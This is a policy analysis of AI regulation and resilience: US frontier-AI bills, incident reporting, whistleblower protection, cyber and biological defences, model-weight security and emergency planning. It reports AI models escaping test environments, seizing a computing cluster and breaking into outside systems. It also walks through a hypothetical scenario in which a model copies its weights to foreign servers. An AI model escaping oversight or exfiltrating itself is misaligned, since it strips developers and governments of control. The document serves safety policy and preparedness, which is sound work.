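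LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. An AI bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. There is some interest in both parties, and on 19 November three House members from both parties released an outline for a broad AI safety bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

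### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the part of these bills that a government is most likely to regret. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to publish, report or undergo audits for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, and laws that protect children would remain in force.

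Supporters want to avoid fifty sets of rules. So far the benefit would be small, because a company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by writing one report within 72 hours. The benefit would grow if more states passed conflicting laws.

If Congress overrode the state laws and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal one, nobody would be checking the companies. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue. An expiry date on the override would also help. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI opposed that draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger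 federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### What reporting would have revealed in 2026

When OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from their test environment in July, they also took over one of the company's computing clusters. IFP concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the takeover. California's SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this incident injured nobody.

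Other companies had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. If an agency had received a report on the first of these incidents within 72 hours, it could have asked every developer to check whether its test systems could reach the internet. These checks would have cost almost nothing and might have uncovered some of the other cases sooner.

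These companies disclosed the break-ins without any clear legal duty, so these cases are poor evidence that developers hide incidents. But the victims might have noticed anyway, so a reporting law matters more for failures with no outside victim, such as a model that deceives its developer within the company's own network.

The federal bills would cover more incidents than the state laws, but probably not all of them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical incident don't require any harm to have occurred. One of these three is "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's breakout would presumably qualify. Anthropic could argue that it hadn't lost control, because its models did what the testers had asked, although to real targets.

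The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts by a model to gain unauthorised access to systems, but it exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. A hacking test is designed to produce hacking, so a company might claim the exemption. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that requires a report whenever a test affects anyone outside it.

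### Employees who see a danger

Employees may know about a problem that their company has not reported. California law already protects workers who report illegal conduct, but a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

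SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, even when nobody has broken the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who found the same evidence while doing other work might not qualify. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would fill most of this gap. It would forbid retaliation against employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Railway workers have had similar protection for years. The bill was still before Congress when IFP reviewed it in August 2026.

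Whistleblower protection is one of the least burdensome measures, because a company that never retaliates has to do almost nothing to comply. It may have to defend itself against some groundless claims from people it dismissed for good reasons. An employee could also reveal trade secrets, so the protection should cover reports made through secure channels to a designated agency, but not every leak to a newspaper.

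### Government tests and assessors inside companies

The American and British governments test frontier models before release by agreement with the developers. Their institutes sometimes run these tests together, and the British institute shares its results with CAISI, the American one. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing.

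In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This could delay useful products. If five companies submitted models in the same month to an office that could test only two, the other three would have to wait. A law could instead guarantee officials a fixed period of access, perhaps three weeks, after which the company could release the model even if testing wasn't finished. Officials would lose the power to block a release but would still get most of the information.

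Some companies now let outside assessors work almost like employees. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

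Incident reports can't include what a company fails to notice, so such assessors are useful even at an honest company. In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its AI agents.

But these assessors are there at the companies' invitation. A company could end the arrangement after an embarrassing report, or redact the finding that officials most need. The FRONTIER Act deals with a similar problem in published documents by making the developer justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Applying that rule to embedded assessors' reports would add very little burden.

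Auditors have a different weakness, since the developer chooses and pays them. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and the developer from making payment depend on the result. A developer could still hire the firm with the most lenient reputation. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the licensed assessors of very large developers remain independent. This is a sensible precaution, but it might reveal the problem only after a few bad audit reports.

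### Is the burden really small?

The best-known claim that required reporting is a low-regret policy concerns a rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 and never finished. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and the measures protecting their model weights to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Winter and Bullock say that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. No company that would have been subject to the rule objected to the basic idea during the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. The rule went no further after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Some conservatives had also argued that the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies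 for national defence, did not authorise the rule.

Reporting takes more than one email, because a company's staff have to collect the test results, have lawyers check them and answer the follow-up questions that the draft rule allowed the bureau to send. But the companies already hold nearly all of this information, so the main expense is a few people's time.

Reporting laws can be expensive when they cover many organisations. In 2024 the US agency that defends critical infrastructure estimated that its planned rule on reporting cyberattacks would cost industry $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion over 11 years. The rule would have covered more than 316,000 organisations, at an average cost to each of about $4,400 over the whole period. A rule for a dozen AI developers could cost each of them a thousand times as much and still cost far less in total. The estimate also suggests that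 reading reports can cost nearly as much as writing them.

Audits are the more expensive part. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing duties in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft. Suppose compliance staff and a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act cost $10 million a year. A company that only just counts as large spends about $333 million a year on AI, so this would be 3% of its spending, compared with 0.3% for one that only just counts as very large. The burden would therefore be heaviest for the smaller challengers, which is a good reason to keep their audits simple.

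Neither percentage includes the outside assessment of very large developers. The assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The assessment goes well beyond telling the government what the company knows, and it is too early to call it low-regret.

### Secrets

A collection of reports on every leading developer's weaknesses would be valuable to foreign spies. The government can limit the damage from a leak by asking for summaries of risk and never for model weights or training code. The FRONTIER Act would restrict the reports to officials who need them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could protect more detailed reports, and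 would send those only to the federal government.

Officials might also use a report against a company they disliked. The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop any government from using a report to regulate or prosecute the company that sent it. Officials could still respond to a danger the report revealed, and prosecutors could rely on evidence they found independently. The protection should make companies more candid, but it may be hard to apply. If a report shows that a safeguard doesn't work, an order to fix it could count as either forbidden regulation or a permitted response to a danger.

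### Paperwork that nobody understands

The number of scheduled reports should be manageable. If ten companies counted as large under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive about 40 summaries of internal use and ten audit reports a year. If each took a specialist two weeks to review, that would be 100 weeks of work, or a little over two full-time jobs. The agency would need to hire only a few people able to judge the reports.

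Vague definitions are a bigger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework uses terms such as "severe risk" without defining them, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control. It adds that, four years after Congress passed the law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. An agency could start with a list of examples, such as a model gaining access to an outside network without permission, and add to it as reports came in. Companies would send some useless reports in the first year, but that seems better than waiting four years for a definition.

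### Companies that stop looking

If a company must report the incidents it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. Suppose good monitoring would uncover ten reportable incidents a year, and reporting each one would cost the company $1 million in staff time and bad publicity. The company would save $10 million a year by switching off the monitoring, at least until something went badly wrong.

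The law should punish a late or missing report much more severely than an incident the company reports promptly. American aviation already works roughly this way for many unintentional errors. Regular reports on internal use also help, because they are due whether or not anything has happened and can describe what the company monitors. An auditor or embedded assessor can then check whether that description is true. Without such a check, the government may not be able to tell whether a company that reports no incidents had none or failed to detect them.

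### Thresholds that go out of date

California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new law. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the best reasoning models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Computing-power thresholds become outdated in the same way. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary adjust its thresholds, but only upwards. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants more power, but it also means that officials could not extend the law to a dangerous model below the thresholds without going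 back to Congress.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department set thresholds based on what a model can do. Such thresholds track the danger more closely than computing power does, but a company might not know whether the law covers its model until it has tested it. Computing power is much easier to measure in advance. A sensible compromise would keep 10^26 operations as the automatic trigger and let officials add a model below it if tests show that it matches the dangerous abilities of models already covered. Officials would have to publish their reasons, and the company could appeal.

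## Which defences are worth building even if AI proves safe?

Governments should help fix widely used software and prepare for pandemics even if they expect advanced AI to be safe, because ordinary hackers and natural diseases already do enough damage to justify the cost. This is the strongest form of the low-regret argument, since a sceptic can accept it without agreeing to any estimate of AI risk. The argument is weaker for DNA screening and for the most expensive ways of protecting model weights from spies.

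The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 show how much damage hackers can do without AI. WannaCry spread to about 150 countries in May and led British hospitals to cancel some 19,000 appointments. It used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In June, NotPetya exploited the same flaw and did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide.

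Companies spend too little on such defences because most of the benefit goes to other people. Thousands of firms may use the same free software library, and each would rather let another firm pay to fix it. Fist, Burga and Hwang add in *Preparing for Launch* that nothing guarantees defensive abilities will grow as fast as offensive ones, so it matters which arrive first.

### How long defenders have

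Dangerous capabilities spread even if the leading companies are careful. In August, IFP put Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. Newer estimates are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and has changed little since.

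A developer whose model looks far behind can quickly catch up with an earlier frontier model. In July the British and American institutes tested the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By November anyone could download its successor, which performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network.

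Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so restrictions on American companies may delay misuse by only about half a year. That delay is much more useful if defenders take advantage of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think restrictions will fail, favour direct defences for much the same reason.

### Finding and patching flaws

An AI model finds a flaw by reading a program's code, guessing where it might fail and writing an input that makes it fail. Someone confirms the result and privately tells the program's maintainers, who write a patch. Users then install it. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check many of Claude's findings before they reach maintainers (Anthropic, 2026).

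AI has made the first step much faster than the others. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, now receive far more reports. Anthropic lowered its totals in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

AI can also write the patches, but less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. These flaws were unusually hard, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released better models since, but the study is a good reason to keep skilled engineers involved.

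Some flaws never make a program crash. For example, a bank's website might let one customer open another's account, and automated tools would not detect the flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using AI to find such flaws, and the simplest ones worked best.

IFP proposes "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort that would give AI security tools and free computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure. If it cost $300 million, it would break even by cutting the chance of another $10 billion attack by three percentage points, counting losses in every country. That reduction seems achievable, so the programme looks low-regret.

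However, most of the money should go to checking reported flaws, fixing them and installing the patches. Suppose AI finds 10,000 real flaws a year and each takes a maintainer eight hours to fix. That is 80,000 hours of work, or about 40 full-time jobs, which might cost $10 million a year. Getting the money to the right volunteers would be harder than raising it. Installation needs funding too, because writing more patches would not have protected the hospitals that failed to install Microsoft's.

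### Rewriting old code

Much of the world's basic software is written in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker can use this mistake to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes by refusing to compile the faulty program or stopping it when it runs. Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory errors.

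IFP's "Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. People would still need to check the translations. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing 200 million lines once would take a million hours, or 500 people working for a year. At $250,000 per person, the review would cost $125 million, which would be worth spending if the rewritten code prevented even one large attack.

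The main risk is that nobody uses the translated code. Maintainers who have worked in C for twenty years may not want to look after Rust code that they didn't write, and translation can add other kinds of errors. Google took a cheaper approach with Android, writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Mainly as a result, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This worked partly because old code has usually had its worst flaws removed. AI may weaken the case for leaving old code alone, since it now finds flaws that people missed for years. A government could start with a few dozen libraries whose maintainers agree in advance to adopt the new version, and expand the programme if they do.

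### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification proves that a program behaves correctly on all inputs, whereas testing tries only some of them. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small, trusted piece of software checks every step. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that an AI model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

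Writing these proofs by hand was slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about three person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler, and 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system.

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 entry points, places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that the compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according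 to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026).

The proofs leave a good deal out:

- They don't cover other ways of using the same libraries, or programs that run several threads at once.
- A library can give a wrong answer without crashing, and most of the proofs would not detect that.
- They apply to RISC-V chips, while most servers and desktop computers use x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what is probably the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux.
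- Verified code can depend on unverified code. The engineer who wrote *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software it ran on.

Specifications are the other weak point. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a standard set of 161 specifications and found arguable mistakes in 80, all of which the set's creators had accepted. A valid proof based on a mistaken specification gives false confidence, which may be worse than having no proof.

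Formal verification is worth public money for small programs that almost everyone uses. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests choosing programs with under 200,000 lines of code, where there are definite plans to adopt the verified version. It is too early to rely on formal verification for whole operating systems or power grids.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

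The largest trial so far found that AI did not significantly help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

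Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though the difference could have been due to chance. They also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their combined estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one. It also excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attack harder.

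The result should lower anyone's estimate of how much those models could help a beginner. But the models are now more than a year old, and the trial didn't test trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes. Most biological defences would be useful even if AI never helped an attacker, because they also work against natural diseases. They take years to build, so a government that waited for a trial to show that AI helps attackers would probably be too late.

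Another reason to start early, according to IFP, is that attackers are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply much faster than the factories and equipment defenders need.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, and screening is meant to stop them from selling the ingredients of a dangerous virus to the wrong person:

1. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order.
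2. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If it finds a match, an expert reviews the order and may ask what the DNA is for.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and reports suspicious customers to the authorities.

Screening DNA orders costs little. If a company flagged 2% of orders and spent $100 of an expert's time checking each one, it would add $2 to the average order. Without AI, the benefit is real but narrow, because screening can't prevent natural pandemics. But people can already misuse DNA synthesis. In 2017, Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had bought by mail.

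Screening by some companies is of limited use if a customer can order from one that doesn't screen. Screening software can also miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that screening tools had missed many toxins redesigned by AI. Even after their makers improved them, the tools missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

American law restricts who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but screening has remained largely voluntary. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. In August 2026, IFP was still asking for the new framework, and it also asked Congress to make screening compulsory through the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary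 too, but the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

A legal duty to screen would mostly burden companies that don't screen now, and it would stop them from undercutting those that do. That makes it low-regret, though more because it costs little than because of its everyday benefits.

### Preparing for any pandemic

IFP wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that uses metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, or in swabs from travellers and patients, so it can reveal a virus that ordinary tests for particular diseases would miss. If infections double every three and a half days, a warning one week earlier lets a government start responding when there are a quarter as many cases.

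If a pandemic like COVID-19 happened once a century, it would cost the United States an average of $160 billion a year, based on Shulman and Thornley's figure for COVID-19. The warning system would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 0.05%. It is probably the best value for money among these defences, but it only helps if someone acts on its warnings.

Protective equipment is cheap as well. Reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers might cost $30 each, or $1.5 billion in total, and last for ten years. They would help in any airborne pandemic and in wildfire smoke. But stockpiles need a permanent budget. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not properly replaced them when COVID-19 arrived.

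Cleaner indoor air would prevent some colds and flu every winter. Flu alone costs the United States about $11 billion a year, so cutting that by 5% would save around $550 million a year. IFP suggests large trials of glycol vapours and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin, before any change to building standards. The trials should come first because most of the evidence comes from laboratories and far-UVC lamps can produce ozone, which irritates the lungs.

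Vaccine capacity is the most expensive of these defences. Fist and colleagues note that the first fully approved mRNA vaccine took nine months to develop, more than ten times faster than normal. IFP wants the government to keep factories ready between pandemics so that production can start quickly. But a factory that rarely makes anything may not be ready. A Baltimore plant that the US government had paid for years to reserve contaminated millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021. Paying such factories to make ordinary vaccines in normal years would keep their staff in practice and recover some of the cost. US policy has recently moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

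### Protecting model weights

A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts because the model runs on computers that the developer controls. A thief who copies the weights escapes these controls and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The thief could also use the model to automate AI research.

RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, according to the attackers each should stop:

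| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords, regular updates |
| SL-2 | Individual professional hackers | Good security across the whole company |
| SL-3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Few copies of the weights, and few people who can reach them |
| SL-4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, strict limits on outgoing data |
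| SL-5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | Specially designed hardware in guarded buildings |

Limits on outgoing data make a model slow to copy because its weights are large. If a model occupies one terabyte and a facility lets out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying the model would take about three years. That limit would suit a small research facility, but a service with millions of users has to send out far more data.

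According to IFP, AI companies can't currently prevent theft by well-resourced states. It cites RAND estimates that a small data centre secure to SL-4 or SL-5 would cost $37–50 million, and a larger one $277–345 million. These estimates cover running models in one facility, and securing every computer used for training would cost much more. Very strict security also slows research, which is why Clark put it on his list of likely regrets.

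Better security protects trade secrets even if AI never causes a catastrophe. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit firms in China. He had copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop. Companies should pay for protection up to about SL-3 because preventing this kind of theft is in their own interest.

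The case for public money begins at SL-4. If a foreign state steals a company's model, the company loses sales but the public bears most of the danger, so the company will tend to spend too little on security. IFP wants the government to write common security guidelines and build a prototype facility that could also hold sensitive government models. The prototype is low-regret at $50 million, but requiring SL-5 for every frontier model is not, at least until someone has shown that researchers can work under it.

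Even perfect security is useful for only a limited time, because rivals reach the same capabilities within months. It is most valuable if AI begins to improve so quickly that a few months' lead matters a great deal.

### Do defensive tools help attackers?

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals, and even a published patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, which they can then exploit on machines that haven't installed it.

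This is a good argument for giving defenders the best models first, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak do, and for helping hospitals and utilities install patches within days. It is a weak argument against the defences themselves, because an installed patch, a respirator or a clean air supply is of almost no use to an attacker. Pathogen monitoring could be abused, though, because sewage and swabs also contain human DNA. The law should require laboratories to discard any human genetic data.

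### Does resilience help against loss of control?

Better computer security helps somewhat while AI systems rely on the same weaknesses as human hackers. The OpenAI models that escaped in July had to break into other organisations' computers, which would have been harder if those computers had been better secured. IFP also suggests testing dangerous models inside the secure facility, where an escape would be less likely. Respirators and vaccines would work against an engineered disease whether a person or an AI had released it.

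These defences would do much less against a system far more capable than the ones used to build them. It could find flaws that today's models miss, or persuade people to help it. It might not need to break in, since companies already give AI agents passwords and permission to change their code. Patching software doesn't stop an agent from misusing that access.

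## What should governments prepare before an AI emergency?

Defences sometimes fail, so a government should decide in advance who would lead its response to an AI emergency, whom they would call, and what they could legally order. Naming a leader, keeping a contact list and running exercises would cost a few million dollars a year, so these steps are clearly low-regret. A legal power to shut down AI systems is riskier, because a government could use it in a false alarm or against its opponents. This power is probably worth having, but only if it is narrow and expires quickly.

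### Planning without guessing the disaster

Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and impact, then plan for the ones at the top. Britain's risk register put a flu pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that the resulting plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

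Ranking works even less well for AI. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk that officials think is less likely than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit is a particular problem when the response would take more than two years to build. Britain's risk register also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

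In capability-based planning, planners imagine many different emergencies, ask what the government would have to do in each, and give priority to the abilities that help in many of them. For example, being able to find out quickly who is renting a group of servers would help against a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped model. The US Department of Homeland Security used this method for a national list of capabilities in 2007, but 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

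To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind they picked three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations of answers. This gave them nearly 30 scenarios. They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, they asked:

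- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, and how much harm would it do to others?

They have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far, and they did the rating themselves. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of the crisis, which mobilising institutions could do in 4% of scenarios. Cutting off a deployed model ranked first under that rule, at 32%. Coordination therefore seems useful almost everywhere but rarely enough on its own.

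Raters judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. Half-finished preparations would be nearly useless if the raters are right that nothing could substitute for a missing capability, but that is hard to judge for an emergency that has never happened. The method also doesn't show which capabilities a particular government already has, or when it should use them.

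### The first day of an escape

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an unreleased model at an American developer copies its weights to servers it has rented from a small cloud company abroad. The evidence that AI systems can do this is thin, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated it "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed had conflicting results. But those studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and AI systems have since taken some of the steps in this scenario. Congressman Ted Lieu writes in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the OpenAI model that broke out in July took tens of thousands of actions.

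Copying a model's weights takes about 17 minutes if they occupy one terabyte and the connection carries one gigabyte a second. The developer's monitoring might flag the transfer, but the engineer on duty would have to work out whether it was a routine backup, a theft or the model copying itself. If the monitoring missed it, the first person to notice might be a fraud investigator at a cloud company.

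**By 5 a.m.** the developer knows what happened, but state reporting laws might not require it to tell anyone. If the developer calls the government anyway, it is unclear who would take charge. CAISI understands the models but can't give orders. The FBI investigates computer crime, and another agency protects critical infrastructure.

**By 8 a.m.**, someone has to stop the copies. The developer can switch off the original but doesn't control the rented servers running the copies. The cloud company could close the account within minutes, and its terms of service would almost certainly allow that. The fastest remedy is therefore to phone the company, provided each side can confirm who the other is. Without a prior arrangement, the company might reasonably suspect fraud if a stranger demanded that it shut down a customer's account. If it refused, American officials would need help from the government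 of the country where the servers are.

**By 2 p.m.**, investigators have found another copy in China. US officials have to persuade the Chinese government that this is an accident, not an attack, and decide how much to reveal about the model. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September would help. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that officials don't have to negotiate from scratch. For example, each side could agree to suspend a suspicious account for 24 hours on request and examine the evidence afterwards.

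Governments can draft public messages before an AI emergency, including one that cancels a false alarm, at almost no cost. By the morning after an emergency begins, the news will be out and people will want to know whether their bank accounts are safe. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it, partly because nobody had prepared a correction.

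The response could still fail if copies of the AI system reached computers that nobody could identify. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may not work once an AI system controls significant resources. By then the government would mostly be protecting hospitals and banks while it searched for the remaining copies.

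### What governments have now

No major government has everything this emergency would require:

| | Plans | Power over a dangerous model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing plans for cyber incidents | No general power designed for AI, though a bill is before Congress | No clear leader |
| Britain | A 2026 assessment tested all 23 of the government's response capabilities | Broad emergency powers that ministers have never prepared to use on AI | No named body responsible for working out what AI emergencies require |
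| European Union | Developers report the worst disruptions of infrastructure within two days | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Reaches the developer, but not a server running a stolen copy |
| China | The national emergency plan covers AI, with separate guidelines for AI companies | Regulators can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service | Rules mostly concern content and ordinary security |

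China has the most detailed written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the country's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and tell companies to prepare, monitor, respond and then review what they did. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

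In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject if there is a threat of serious damage. But the Labour MP Alex Sobel was partly right when he told the House of Commons in June that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Ministers would have to write the regulations during the crisis, and data centres might have no safe way to carry them out.

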